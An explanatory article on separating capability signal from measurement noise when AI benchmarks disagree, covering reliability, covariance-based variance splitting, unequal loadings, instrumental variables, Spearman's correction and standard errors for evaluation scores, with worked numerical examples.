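# Separating signal from noise when AI benchmarks disagree about capability

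## What does a benchmark score measure, and what counts as noise?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run several AI models on the same benchmark and compare their scores, usually the percentage of tasks solved, to judge which model is most capable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists 84 benchmarks with over 4.5 million items in total, covering tasks from competition mathematics to operating a web browser. Two benchmarks often rank the same models differently. Psychologists encountered this problem long ago with intelligence tests and school exams. Their statistical methods can split the differences between scores into a part due to capability and a part due to other causes, if certain assumptions about the errors hold.

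In September 2026, for example, benchmarks disagreed about whether OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 166 and Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But in the results table of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Fable 5.1 leads by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (a hard test of expert knowledge and reasoning, here with tools allowed). Astra leads in other rows of the table, including FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where it scores 97.6% and Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%.

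Benchmarks also disagreed about how the next generation of models ranked. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the firm's own composite index, but puts Astra ahead on building 3D scenes (1318 to 1271) and on robotics (79 to 75). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows (53.9% to 51.4%) but loses to it on a software engineering test (61.2% to 69.9%).

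### A score as capability plus error

Call two benchmarks A and B, and use the same letters for a model's scores on them. The simplest account of the two scores is

A = S + e(A)

B = S + e(B)

S is the model's latent capability, which nobody observes directly and researchers infer from scores. The term e(A) is the measurement error, or noise, in the score on A. It includes everything in that score other than S, whether that part varies between runs or stays the same. An instrument is anything that yields a measurement of capability, so A, B and composite indexes such as Epoch's are all instruments.

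The table shows five invented models. In real life only the columns for A and B would be visible.

| Model | S | e(A) | Score on A | e(B) | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | +5 | 51 | −2 | 44 |
| 2 | 58 | −5 | 53 | +14 | 72 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 62 | −5 | 57 | −14 | 48 |
| 5 | 74 | +5 | 79 | +2 | 76 |

Benchmarks A and B disagree about models 2 and 4. Model 4 leads by 4 points on A, while model 2 leads by 24 on B. Model 4's true lead is 4 points, so B ranks the pair incorrectly despite showing the larger gap. A also makes an error by placing model 3 above model 4.

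The *variance* of a column measures how spread out its values are. It is the average of the squared distances between each model's value and the column's average. The average score on A is 60, the models' distances from it are −9, −7, 0, −3 and 19, and their squares average 100. (Statisticians who treat the five models as a sample from a larger population divide by four instead of five, which leaves the ratios below unchanged.) The same calculation gives a variance of 80 for S, 20 for e(A), 80 for e(B) and 160 for B. So A's variance is 80 from signal plus 20 from noise, and B's is 80 from signal plus 80 from noise.

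*Reliability* is the share of a score's variance that is signal. It is 80/100, or 0.80, for A and 80/160, or 0.50, for B.

*Covariance* measures whether two columns move together. It is the average, across models, of each model's distance from the average on A multiplied by its distance from the average on B. Here the products are 144, −84, 0, 36 and 304, which add up to 400 and average 80. A positive covariance means that models above average on one benchmark tend to be above average on the other. Since its size depends on the units, people usually divide it by the square roots of the two variances to get the *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1. Here the correlation is 80/(10 × 12.65), or about 0.63. Two benchmarks can correlate quite well and still rank a particular pair of models in opposite orders.

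Reliability also depends on which models are in the comparison. If we drop models 1 and 5, the remaining three have capabilities of 58, 60 and 62. The variance of S falls to 2.7 while the variance of the scores on A is 8.2, so the reliability of A drops from 0.80 to 0.32, even though the benchmark and the scores are unchanged. Comparisons at the frontier are similar. The top three models in Lee's account stand at 166, 164 and 162, and an index that separates weak models from strong ones very well may still be poor at ordering those three. Uncertainty estimates matter most in these close comparisons. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives better-justified estimates as one reason for a new statistical model behind the index.

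The equations assume that a one-unit rise in S raises both scores by one point, but real benchmarks need not behave this way. The number of points a score moves per unit of S is the benchmark's *loading*. If A had a loading of one half and the same errors, its signal variance would fall from 80 to 20 and its reliability would fall to 0.50. Loadings probably differ a good deal in practice. In OpenAI's table, the same five models span 24.4 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 3.4 points on GPQA Diamond, a science exam on which all of them score above 92%. The narrow spread on GPQA Diamond is consistent with saturation, where scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark stops separating models. But the spread of scores also includes noise, so it doesn't measure the loading directly.

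### Chance, flaws and different abilities

The error terms lump together things that behave very differently.

Some of the disagreement between two benchmarks is due to chance. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and a different sample of questions might favor a different model. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging results over more questions or runs.

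Repeating a test does not reduce the error caused by a fixed flaw in the benchmark. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, describe GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems in which about 8.8% of the items contain errors. On one item, the grading accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so a model that habitually writes out the cents will lose that mark every time it takes the test. Flaws like this distort comparisons when they lower some models' scores more than others. A flaw that took the same number of points from every model would not affect a comparison, because it would change the average but not the variance.

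Truong and colleagues report that removing the faulty items moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth of eleven models to second and raised its score from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removal alone can't produce that large a change. Even if the model had failed every deleted item, its score on the remaining 91.2% of the test would be only 80.9/91.2, or 88.7%, which would put it seventh in the revised ranking. Either the answers were also regraded or the two rankings come from different runs. The "$7.00" example still illustrates a fixed flaw, but the seven-place jump is a poor guide to how much such flaws usually matter.

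Another possibility is that both benchmarks work well but test different things. Lee splits Epoch's index by subject and finds that Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If that is right, Astra has a stable strength that raises its score on a mathematics benchmark but not on a coding benchmark. In the equations, this benchmark-specific ability can only be part of e(A) or e(B), even though it is a real property of the model.

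It is hard to tell from the scores alone which of these is the cause. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 1,792 questions for Humanity's Last Exam. With that many, luck in individual answers moves a score by roughly one percentage point, so the 7.8-point gap on that exam is very unlikely to be luck of that kind. The two other Claude models with a listed score got 63.8% and 63.6%, also well above Astra, which points to a stable cause. Claude models could know more or search better, or the tools and settings of the runs could explain the gap, and the scores are consistent with both. Subject labels don't resolve the question either. In every coding row of OpenAI's table that includes both models, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by between 0.9 and 6.7 points, while Lee found the reverse for software engineering.

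### Noise for whom?

Whether a benchmark-specific ability counts as noise depends on what the user of the score wants to know. For someone tracking the general progress of AI, S should be whatever mathematics, coding and other abilities have in common, so Astra's extra strength in mathematics belongs in e(A). A mathematician choosing an assistant cares about that strength, so S should include it, even though the scores are the same.

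Whether the software around a model counts as signal or noise depends on what the reader wants to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) measure a model together with its harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which it runs. Part of the measured ability therefore belongs to the harness. That part is signal for a company buying the whole product, but error for a researcher comparing the underlying models. Effort settings also affect scores. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi observes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting but only ties for first place, at 62, one notch down. OpenAI claimed that Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and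 Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the two models were at different effort settings, and the scores covered 122 tasks for Astra and 113 for Fable. How much of that lead is signal for a buyer depends on whether the buyer would run the models at those settings.

A user may care about something that no benchmark in the comparison captures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index may still rank the models correctly, but the S it measures is different from the S an employer cares about.

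### Why a score needs a theory

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that every evaluation is an inference, because a score is evidence of capability only under assumptions about what capability is and how it produces answers. Evaluators usually assume classical test theory without stating it. Truong and colleagues trace this theory to Spearman in 1904 and Edgeworth in 1888. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, where the error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. Item response theory, a rival from the same tradition, analyzes individual questions. In its simplest form, a model's chance of answering correctly depends only on its ability minus the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. Classical test theory thus defines capability as the accuracy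 expected over many similar tests, while item response theory defines it as the hidden quantity that generates that accuracy.

Jo and Wilson think the usual theory is wrong for AI models because small changes in wording systematically alter a model's answers. So they keep the random error term in the equation and add terms for the question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context. They prove that if a benchmark's wordings all resemble one another, its scores are not enough to separate true performance from the effect of wording. A score of 60 could be a true 60 with no wording effect, or a true 55 with wording that adds 5 points, and the data would look identical.

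Their remedy is to reword every question many times and average the results. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks, and in 38 of the 56 combinations the original benchmark gave a systematically different result from the reworded one, by as much as 15 percentage points. On a task about rhymes, the original wording underestimated one Llama model and overestimated one Qwen model. Bias that differs between models in this way is harmful because it can change their rankings. The models were old and had at most seven billion parameters, so the 15-point figure should not be assumed to apply to a system like Astra, though Jo and Wilson also found some bias in OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

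The remedy assumes that wording effects cancel out over all the natural ways of asking a question, and somebody has to decide which rewordings are natural. At best, averaging over the rewordings gives a model's true accuracy on those questions. Jo and Wilson leave aside validity, which is whether the questions test the capability that the user cares about. The "true score" of classical test theory therefore differs from S. It is specific to one test, and it can contain fixed flaws and benchmark-specific abilities, which are part of the error in the equations for A and B.

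### The assumption about the errors

With two benchmarks there is a way to get at S without repairing either of them first, but it needs a strong assumption: e(A) and e(B) are unrelated to S and unrelated to each other. In symbols,

Cov(S, e(A)) = 0, Cov(S, e(B)) = 0, Cov(e(A), e(B)) = 0.

The five invented models satisfy this assumption exactly, because the products of their two errors (−10, −70, 0, 70 and 10) add up to zero. The products for five real models would almost never add up to exactly zero, even if the assumption held for models in general, so in practice the method needs many more models.

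Either part of the assumption can fail. Errors become related to S when a benchmark saturates, because the ceiling holds the strongest models' scores below their capability and makes their errors negative. Errors become related to each other when something other than capability, such as leaked questions from both benchmarks, raises both of a model's scores. The two scores can still agree closely when this happens, so they can't reveal the problem on their own. Model 5 scored 79 and 76, and the table put its capability at 74. A model with a capability of 64 and errors of +15 and +12 would have the same two scores.

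## What can two benchmarks reveal if their errors are unrelated?

If the errors on A and B are unrelated to capability and to each other, the two sets of scores are enough to work out how much of each benchmark's variance is signal. This doesn't require observing capability or knowing which benchmark scores a particular model correctly.

Five models are too few for this, so suppose researchers run A and B on 40 models. The variance of A is still 100 and the covariance is still 80. The variance of B falls from 160 to 120, because two of the five earlier models had 14-point errors on B, and errors that large are rarer in the larger group.

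### Splitting the variance

Substitute S + e(A) for A and S + e(B) for B. The covariance of two sums is the total of the covariances between their parts, so

Cov(A, B) = Var(S) + Cov(S, e(B)) + Cov(e(A), S) + Cov(e(A), e(B)).

Var(S) appears because a variable's covariance with itself is its variance. The other three terms are zero by assumption, so the covariance of the scores equals the signal variance. Only capability can make the two scores rise and fall together, because they share nothing else.

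The same substitution gives Var(A) = Var(S) + Var(e(A)), because A's error is unrelated to S. Whatever part of a benchmark's variance isn't signal must be noise:

Var(e(A)) = Var(A) − Cov(A, B)

Var(e(B)) = Var(B) − Cov(A, B)

For the 40 models, the signal variance is 80, and the noise variance is 20 for A and 40 for B. The reliability is therefore 80/100 = 0.80 for A and 80/120 = 0.67 for B, and the correlation between the scores is 80/√(100 × 120) = 0.73.

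The difference A − B gives a check on the arithmetic. Subtracting one score from the other cancels S and leaves e(A) − e(B), whose variance should be 20 + 40 = 60. Calculated directly from the scores, Var(A − B) is 100 + 120 − 2 × 80, which is also 60. Both calculations rearrange the same algebra and would agree for any three starting numbers, so the match is not evidence that the errors are unrelated. Two benchmarks provide two variances and a covariance, and the model has three unknowns, so it always fits exactly and no data remain to test it.

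The statistician F. E. Grubbs published these estimators in 1948, in *On Estimating Precision of Measuring Instruments and Product Variability*. O'Bryon (1977) reproduces them in *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability*, a report for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. One use he has in mind is destructive testing, where engineers can't repeat an event to see how much their readings of it vary. Instead, two instruments record each event, and the covariance of their readings estimates how much the events themselves differ. The problem is the same when AI models replace the events and benchmarks replace the instruments. O'Bryon assumes that the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, which makes the covariance the maximum likelihood estimate of the signal (the value that makes the observed data most probable), but the split requires only the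 three zero covariances.

### How far 40 models go

These formulas hold exactly for an unlimited population of models. With 40 models, the variances and the covariance are estimates, so subtracting one from another leaves considerable uncertainty.

A's noise estimate, Var(A) − Cov(A, B), equals the covariance between A and the difference A − B. For normal data, the sampling variance of a covariance is the product of the two variances plus the square of the covariance, all divided by the number of models minus one. Here that is (100 × 60 + 20²)/39, or 164, so A's estimated noise variance of 20 has a standard error of about 13. By the same method, B's noise variance is 40 with a standard error of 15, and the signal variance is 80 with a standard error of 22. The gap of 20 between the two noise variances has a standard error of 24, so 40 models aren't enough to establish that B is the noisier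 benchmark, even if every assumption holds.

A's noise estimate would be negative in about 5% of samples of this size. O'Bryon warns that small samples, outlying observations and recording errors can produce negative estimates. He passes on a suggestion to add the size of the negative figure to the other instrument's noise estimate and use the total as an overall estimate of error. If A's variance had been 75, its noise estimate would be −5 and B's would still be 40, so the suggestion would give 45. But the difference A − B would have a variance of only 35, and the two noise variances have to add up to that. Setting A's noise to zero and B's to 35 would fit the scores better.

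O'Bryon also advises keeping the true variation small, or the sample large, when measuring noise. If the 40 models had a signal variance of 15 instead of 80, the standard error on A's noise would fall from 13 to 8. Testing models of similar ability therefore gives a more precise estimate of a benchmark's noise.

The correlation is uncertain too. The usual method converts it to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly normal, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.73 becomes 0.93 on that scale, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.25, which converts back to 0.54 to 0.85. Real comparisons often have fewer models than this example. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) applies the method to published correlations between public and hidden rankings of AI agents. A correlation of 0.69 from a sample of 20 has an interval of 0.35 to 0.87. A correlation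 of −0.13 from a sample of 13 has an interval of −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with almost anything except strong agreement.

The interval of 0.54 to 0.85 also assumes that the 40 models are independent. Developers release models in families that share training data and methods, so the members of a family may share errors as well as capability. In the extreme case of ten distinct models, each in four near-identical versions, the interval widens to about 0.19 to 0.93.

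### When one benchmark moves more than the other

The split also assumes that the two benchmarks have equal loadings (points gained per unit of capability). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a more general model, x = Lf + e, in which each benchmark has its own loading. Here x stands for the scores, f for the capabilities, L for the loadings and e for the errors.

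For A and B, use A's points as the unit of capability, so that A's loading is 1, and call B's loading b. Then

Cov(A, B) = b × Var(S)

Var(A) = Var(S) + Var(e(A))

Var(B) = b² × Var(S) + Var(e(B))

There are now four unknowns (b, the signal variance and the two noise variances) but still only three numbers from the data to estimate them, so every row of this table fits the same scores exactly.

| B's loading | Var(S) | Noise in A | Noise in B | Reliability of A | Reliability of B |
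|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 0 | 56 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1.10 | 73 | 27 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.25 | 64 | 36 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 1.50 | 53 | 47 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

With a loading of 1.25 for B, the signal variance is 64, and the noise variance is 36 for A and 20 for B. B is now the more reliable benchmark, although A was more reliable under equal loadings. The two are equally reliable when B moves only about 10% more than A per unit of capability.

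We can set a minimum for both reliabilities without knowing the loading. In every row the two reliabilities multiply to 0.53, the square of the correlation. Since neither can exceed 1, neither can be below 0.53. This minimum is uncertain because the interval around the correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, and squaring those endpoints gives a range of 0.29 to 0.72.

Dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation puts both benchmarks on a common scale but doesn't solve the problem. It makes the two variances equal, so applying the split to the rescaled scores gives equal reliabilities. This amounts to choosing a row close to the middle row of the table without any evidence for it.

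Borga (2022), in *Investigating the agreement between methods of different precision*, describes the same ambiguity in medicine. Researchers comparing two ways of measuring blood pressure, for example, often plot the difference between the readings against their average. A slope is meant to show a difference in scale, where one method's readings change more than the other's for the same change in blood pressure. A difference in noise also produces a slope, and the two effects can cancel. Borga simulated two methods with loadings of 1.0 and 0.9. The true slope was −0.10, but the standard plot showed 0.01 when one method had enough extra noise. He concludes that, without repeated measurements, researchers generally can't tell a difference in scale from a difference in noise. For benchmarks, repeated runs would help only with the part of the error that changes between runs.

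Equal loadings can be a very poor assumption. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 language models that judge other models' answers. The judges' scores span 13.5 points on the benchmark MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench. If the standard deviations differ by the same factor of about 4.5, JudgeBench has roughly 20 times the variance of MT-Bench. Equal loadings would then mean that at least 95% of the variance on JudgeBench is noise, because its signal variance couldn't exceed the total variance of MT-Bench. It's much more likely that JudgeBench separates the judges better, or that the two benchmarks test different things. *Reliability without Validity* suggests that both are true.

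Unequal loadings can also cause negative noise estimates. Suppose the signal variance is 80, B's loading is 1.25, and A's noise variance is 10. Then A's variance is 90, the covariance is 100, and the formula gives −10 for A's noise variance. With more models, the estimate would get closer to −10, not to the true value of 10.

A third benchmark, C, can determine B's loading relative to A's if its errors are unrelated to those of A and B. Cov(B, C) and Cov(A, C) then differ only because the first includes B's loading and the second includes A's, so dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of the loadings. If Cov(B, C) is 75 and Cov(A, C) is 60, B's loading is 1.25 times A's. O'Bryon's formulas for three or more instruments assume equal loadings and average the covariances to estimate the signal. With equal loadings and unrelated errors, the covariances should differ only by sampling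 error, so a clear difference would show that the loadings are unequal or that some of the errors are related.

### A narrower set of models

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models are tested, as reliability does. Suppose the researchers return to equal loadings and keep only models near the frontier, whose capabilities have a variance of 15. The noise variance is still 20 for A and 40 for B, so the total variances are now 35 and 55, and the correlation is 15/√(35 × 55), or 0.34. The reliabilities fall to 0.43 for A and 0.27 for B.

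The correlation falls from 0.73 for all the models to 0.34 for the frontier only because the frontier models vary less in capability. The two correlations alone can't distinguish this from the benchmarks no longer measuring the same thing. With a dozen frontier models, the 95% interval around 0.34 would run from −0.29 to 0.77, which includes 0.73.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the reference group matters with real models. To study AI prices, Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. The variance of true capability is 0.825 around the average of all the models, but 0.275 around the average of models that went on sale in the same month. He calculates each model's reliability as the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the model's squared standard error. For a model with the median standard error of 0.135, the choice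 of reference group hardly matters (0.98 against 0.94). For a poorly measured model with a standard error of 0.5, reliability falls from 0.77 when it is compared with all the models to 0.52 when it is compared with those from the same month.

Noise measured in points carries over to a new set of models better than reliability does. If A's noise variance is 20 for every model, the gap between any two models on A, including two frontier models, contains noise with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 points. This may not hold when scores saturate.

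If researchers choose the narrower set by keeping the top scorers on A, they favor models whose errors on A happened to be positive. A less capable model needs a larger positive error to qualify, so capability and error become negatively related within the set and the split no longer works. In the extreme case where they keep only models with identical scores on A, the covariance with B is zero however much the models differ in capability. Choosing models by release date or by the computing power used in training avoids this particular bias.

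### Flattened slopes and instrumental variables

People often use benchmark scores to predict something else. Suppose a company counts the customer requests each of the 40 models resolves in a day, Y, and finds the straight line that best predicts Y from A. Suppose also that Y actually rises by 2 for each point of capability.

The slope of that line is Cov(A, Y)/Var(A). A's error is unrelated to customer requests, so the covariance is 2 × 80 = 160, the same as for capability itself. But A's variance includes noise, so the slope is 160/100 = 1.6 instead of 2. With B as the predictor, it is 160/120, or 1.33. In both cases, the result is the true slope multiplied by the benchmark's reliability. Noise flattens the line because models with high scores on A got them partly through positive errors, which don't help them resolve requests.

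*Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) explains that to undo this flattening, researchers must know or guess the variance of the noise, the variance of the signal, or the ratio between them. The split between A and B provides this information if the loadings are equal.

There is another way that doesn't need the split. The company can use B as an *instrumental variable*, which is a second variable that picks out the part of A due to capability. (The term comes from economics and has nothing to do with whether B is an instrument in the sense of a measuring device.) First it predicts A from B, with a slope of 80/120. Then it finds how Y changes with that predicted value of A. The two steps reduce to one ratio:

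Cov(B, Y)/Cov(B, A) = 160/80 = 2

This recovers the true slope. B's noise affects neither covariance, and B's loading cancels because it multiplies both. The method therefore works even when we can't tell from the data which benchmark is noisier.

*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) lists the conditions: B must be related to capability, its error must be unrelated to A's, and B must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. The last condition would fail if, for example, a software setup that raised scores on B also helped the models resolve requests.

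Jerzak and Jessee also show that the method gives the wrong slope when scores are standardized, which is very common when the quantity of interest has no natural unit. In the running example, capability has a standard deviation of √80, or 8.94, so the true slope per standard deviation of capability is 2 × 8.94 = 17.9. Regressing Y on standardized A gives 160/10, or 16.0. This is too low, but only by the square root of A's reliability, because dividing A by its inflated standard deviation offsets part of the bias. Using B as an instrumental variable gives 20.0, which is too high by the same factor. This slope is per standard deviation of A, and one standard deviation of capability is only 0.89 standard deviations of A.

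Jerzak and Jessee correct the ordinary slope by dividing it by the square root of the correlation between two measures. This assumes the measures are equally noisy, such as scores from two halves of one test, so they run the calculation with each measure in turn and average the results. A and B aren't equally noisy, but averaging works well here. Starting from A gives 18.7 and starting from B gives 17.1, for an average of 17.9. In a survey of 3,059 Americans, they used a four-question test of political knowledge to predict how strongly people saw voting as a duty. The ordinary slope was 0.42, the instrumental-variable slope was 1.14 and the corrected slope was 0.62. They judge these methods against a full statistical model of the questions and the outcome together, which gave 0.67.

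Another popular method makes the flattening worse by replacing each estimated score with random draws from its range of plausible values, to represent uncertainty. If the draws ignore the outcome, they add noise to the predictor, and in the voting example the slope fell to 0.20. Zhu used draws of this kind to estimate how fast AI prices fell after adjusting for capability. The draws reduced the slope of price on capability to a median of 0.61 times its value without them. A flatter slope means a smaller adjustment for improvements in the models on sale, so the estimated fall in price was about 40% a year instead of 59%.

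Neither figure is clearly right. Zhu notes that the draws bias the slope toward zero and that the 59% ignores measurement error. He also tried a standard correction that pulls each estimate toward the average for its month of release. The median slope fell from 1.00 to 0.82, although the simple formula suggests that correcting for noise should steepen it. That formula treats all models as equally well measured, but the standard errors in his data range from 0.033 to 3.337.

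### Spearman's correction

Noise weakens correlations as well as slopes. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, noise leaves their covariance alone but increases both of their standard deviations, which are in the denominator of the correlation. Spearman's correction, from 1904, reverses this:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

In the running example, the correction gives 0.73/√(0.80 × 0.67), or 1. The reliabilities came from a calculation that assumed A and B measure a single shared capability, so this result can't show that they do. The product of those reliabilities always equals the square of the correlation, so the answer would be 1 for any pair of benchmarks with a positive correlation. To learn something from the correction, researchers need reliabilities from another source, such as repeated measurements. If repeated measurements showed that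 each benchmark had a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation would be 0.73/0.90, or 0.81, so the stable parts of the two scores would not be identical.

The correction can also give impossible results when the reliabilities are low, as Li and Ni (2026) found with image data in *Measured or Real?*. They used the size of a neural network's error early in training and how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates as two scores for how difficult a picture is to learn. The pictures came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and about 500 training pictures per class. Li and Ni trained the network with two random seeds, averaged each score over the seeds, and corrected the correlation between the scores within each class. In 70 of the 100 classes the result was larger than 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

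These absurd values come from dividing by a number close to zero. Reliabilities are estimates, and some of the estimates for CIFAR-100 were near zero or negative, down to −0.06. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.3 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.01 and 0.30, the corrected correlation is about 5.5.

Estimating the reliabilities from different seeds than the correlation keeps the same luck from entering both, but Li and Ni prove that the corrected correlation still has infinite mean squared error over the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive. The error is infinite because an estimated reliability lands just above zero too often. Halving the estimate doubles the square of the corrected correlation. If the estimate is about half as likely to fall between 0.005 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on toward zero, each of these intervals adds about the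 same amount to the average squared error, and there are infinitely many of them. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions, but it does assume that the chance of landing in a small interval above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width. Instrumental variables have the same weakness because they also divide by an estimate that may be close to zero.

An infinite average error is often less serious in practice than it sounds, because the estimates that cause it become exponentially rarer as the number of units grows, and may never occur when reliabilities are well above zero. But when reliabilities are low, cutting impossible values back to 1 or −1 may not be enough. In a simulation with 50 units, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, this gave a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

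Li and Ni propose correcting only when a significance test shows that both reliabilities are above zero. If either fails, researchers report the uncorrected correlation and say that it is uncorrected. If both pass, they divide by the upper ends of the confidence intervals for the reliabilities, which tends to undercorrect. In the simulation with 50 units, at least one reliability failed the test in 87% of runs, so the rule usually changed nothing and its error was also 0.12. With 500 units, this happened in only 12% of runs, and the error was 0.048, against 0.105 without correction. When the true correlation was 0.8 and there were 50 units, however, the rule had an error of 0.42, against 0.29 for a rival method.

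Their rule raised the correlation between the two difficulty scores from 0.64 to 0.88 when applied to all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, with each score taken from a different seed to keep the errors unrelated. Comparisons of AI models have far smaller samples. A correlation across forty models, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.67, is probably safe to correct if the reliabilities come from repeated measurements. A dozen frontier models with reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.27 are much closer to the conditions under which the test rejected most corrections, so the uncorrected correlation of 0.34, with its wide interval, is the better number to report.

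## How much does one benchmark's score change when it is measured again?

Repeated measurements can supply the reliabilities that Spearman's correction needs, but researchers can repeat a benchmark in several ways. They can draw new questions, reuse the same ones, reword the prompt, change the grader or run the model through different software. The score may change by a point or two or by as much as 80 points, so an error bar means little unless we know how the researchers repeated the benchmark.

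### A new sample of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard sampling statistics to AI benchmarks at a time when most developers published scores without error bars. He treats the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that its designers could have used. The score then estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool. For right-or-wrong questions, its standard error is

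√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Suppose benchmark A from the running example has 200 questions. A model with A's average score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 points, and a 95% interval from about 53% to 67%. FrontierMath Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so a score of 50% there has a standard error of 7.6 points and an interval from about 35% to 65%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

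The formula works badly near 0% or 100%. For a model that solves 42 of 43 problems, it gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an interval that extends past 100%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that always stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 88% to 99.6%.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

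clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If the model tends to pass or fail the questions in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. DROP is therefore about as informative as 1,030 independent questions (9,622/3.05²). The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

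### Fresh answers to the same questions

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the randomness in a model's answers from the luck of the question sample:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The data variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question. The prediction variance measures how much its answers to a single question vary, averaged over the questions. For a score of 60%, the two variances add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per question. If each contributes half, the model's scores on repeated runs of A's 200 questions will have a standard deviation of √(0.12/200), or 2.4 points, although the full standard error is 3.5 points. A model with the same score that always gave the same answers would show no variation between runs, but its standard error would still be 3.5 points.

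Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents at the command line, for basing their confidence intervals only on variation between runs. Such intervals would be appropriate only for readers who care about the benchmark's particular questions, as they might with a list of famous open problems.

Averaging K answers to each question divides the prediction variance by K but does not change the data variance. Four answers per question would lower the standard error on A from 3.5 to 2.7 points, and no number of answers could bring it below 2.4. Counting repeated answers as extra questions understates the standard error. With ten answers to each question, the simple formula applied to all 2,000 answers gives 1.1 points, but the correct value is 2.6.

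Developers can also reduce a model's randomness by lowering its *temperature*, the setting that controls how often it departs from its most likely answer. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The prediction variance falls to zero, but the data variance triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

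### Two models on the same questions

If two models answer separate samples of questions, their error variances add up. For two models near 60% on 200 questions each, the standard error of the gap is √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points. If they answer the same questions, a hard sample lowers both scores and part of the error cancels:

Var(gap) = Var(first model) + Var(second model) − 2 × Cov(first model, second model)

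Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. The running example shows why this could happen. If the same questions are hard for both models, the data variance cancels and only the two models' prediction variances remain, which add up to 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. This equals the total variance for one model, so the standard error of the gap is also 3.5 points.

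Averaging helps more here than it does for a single score, because all the remaining variance is prediction variance. Four answers per question would halve the error on the gap to 1.7 points. Real models differ in which questions are hard for them, so some data variance usually remains. Wang estimates that, without pairing or averaging, a typical pair of models needs an 11-point gap on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for statistical significance. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and together they lower it to between 2 and 4.

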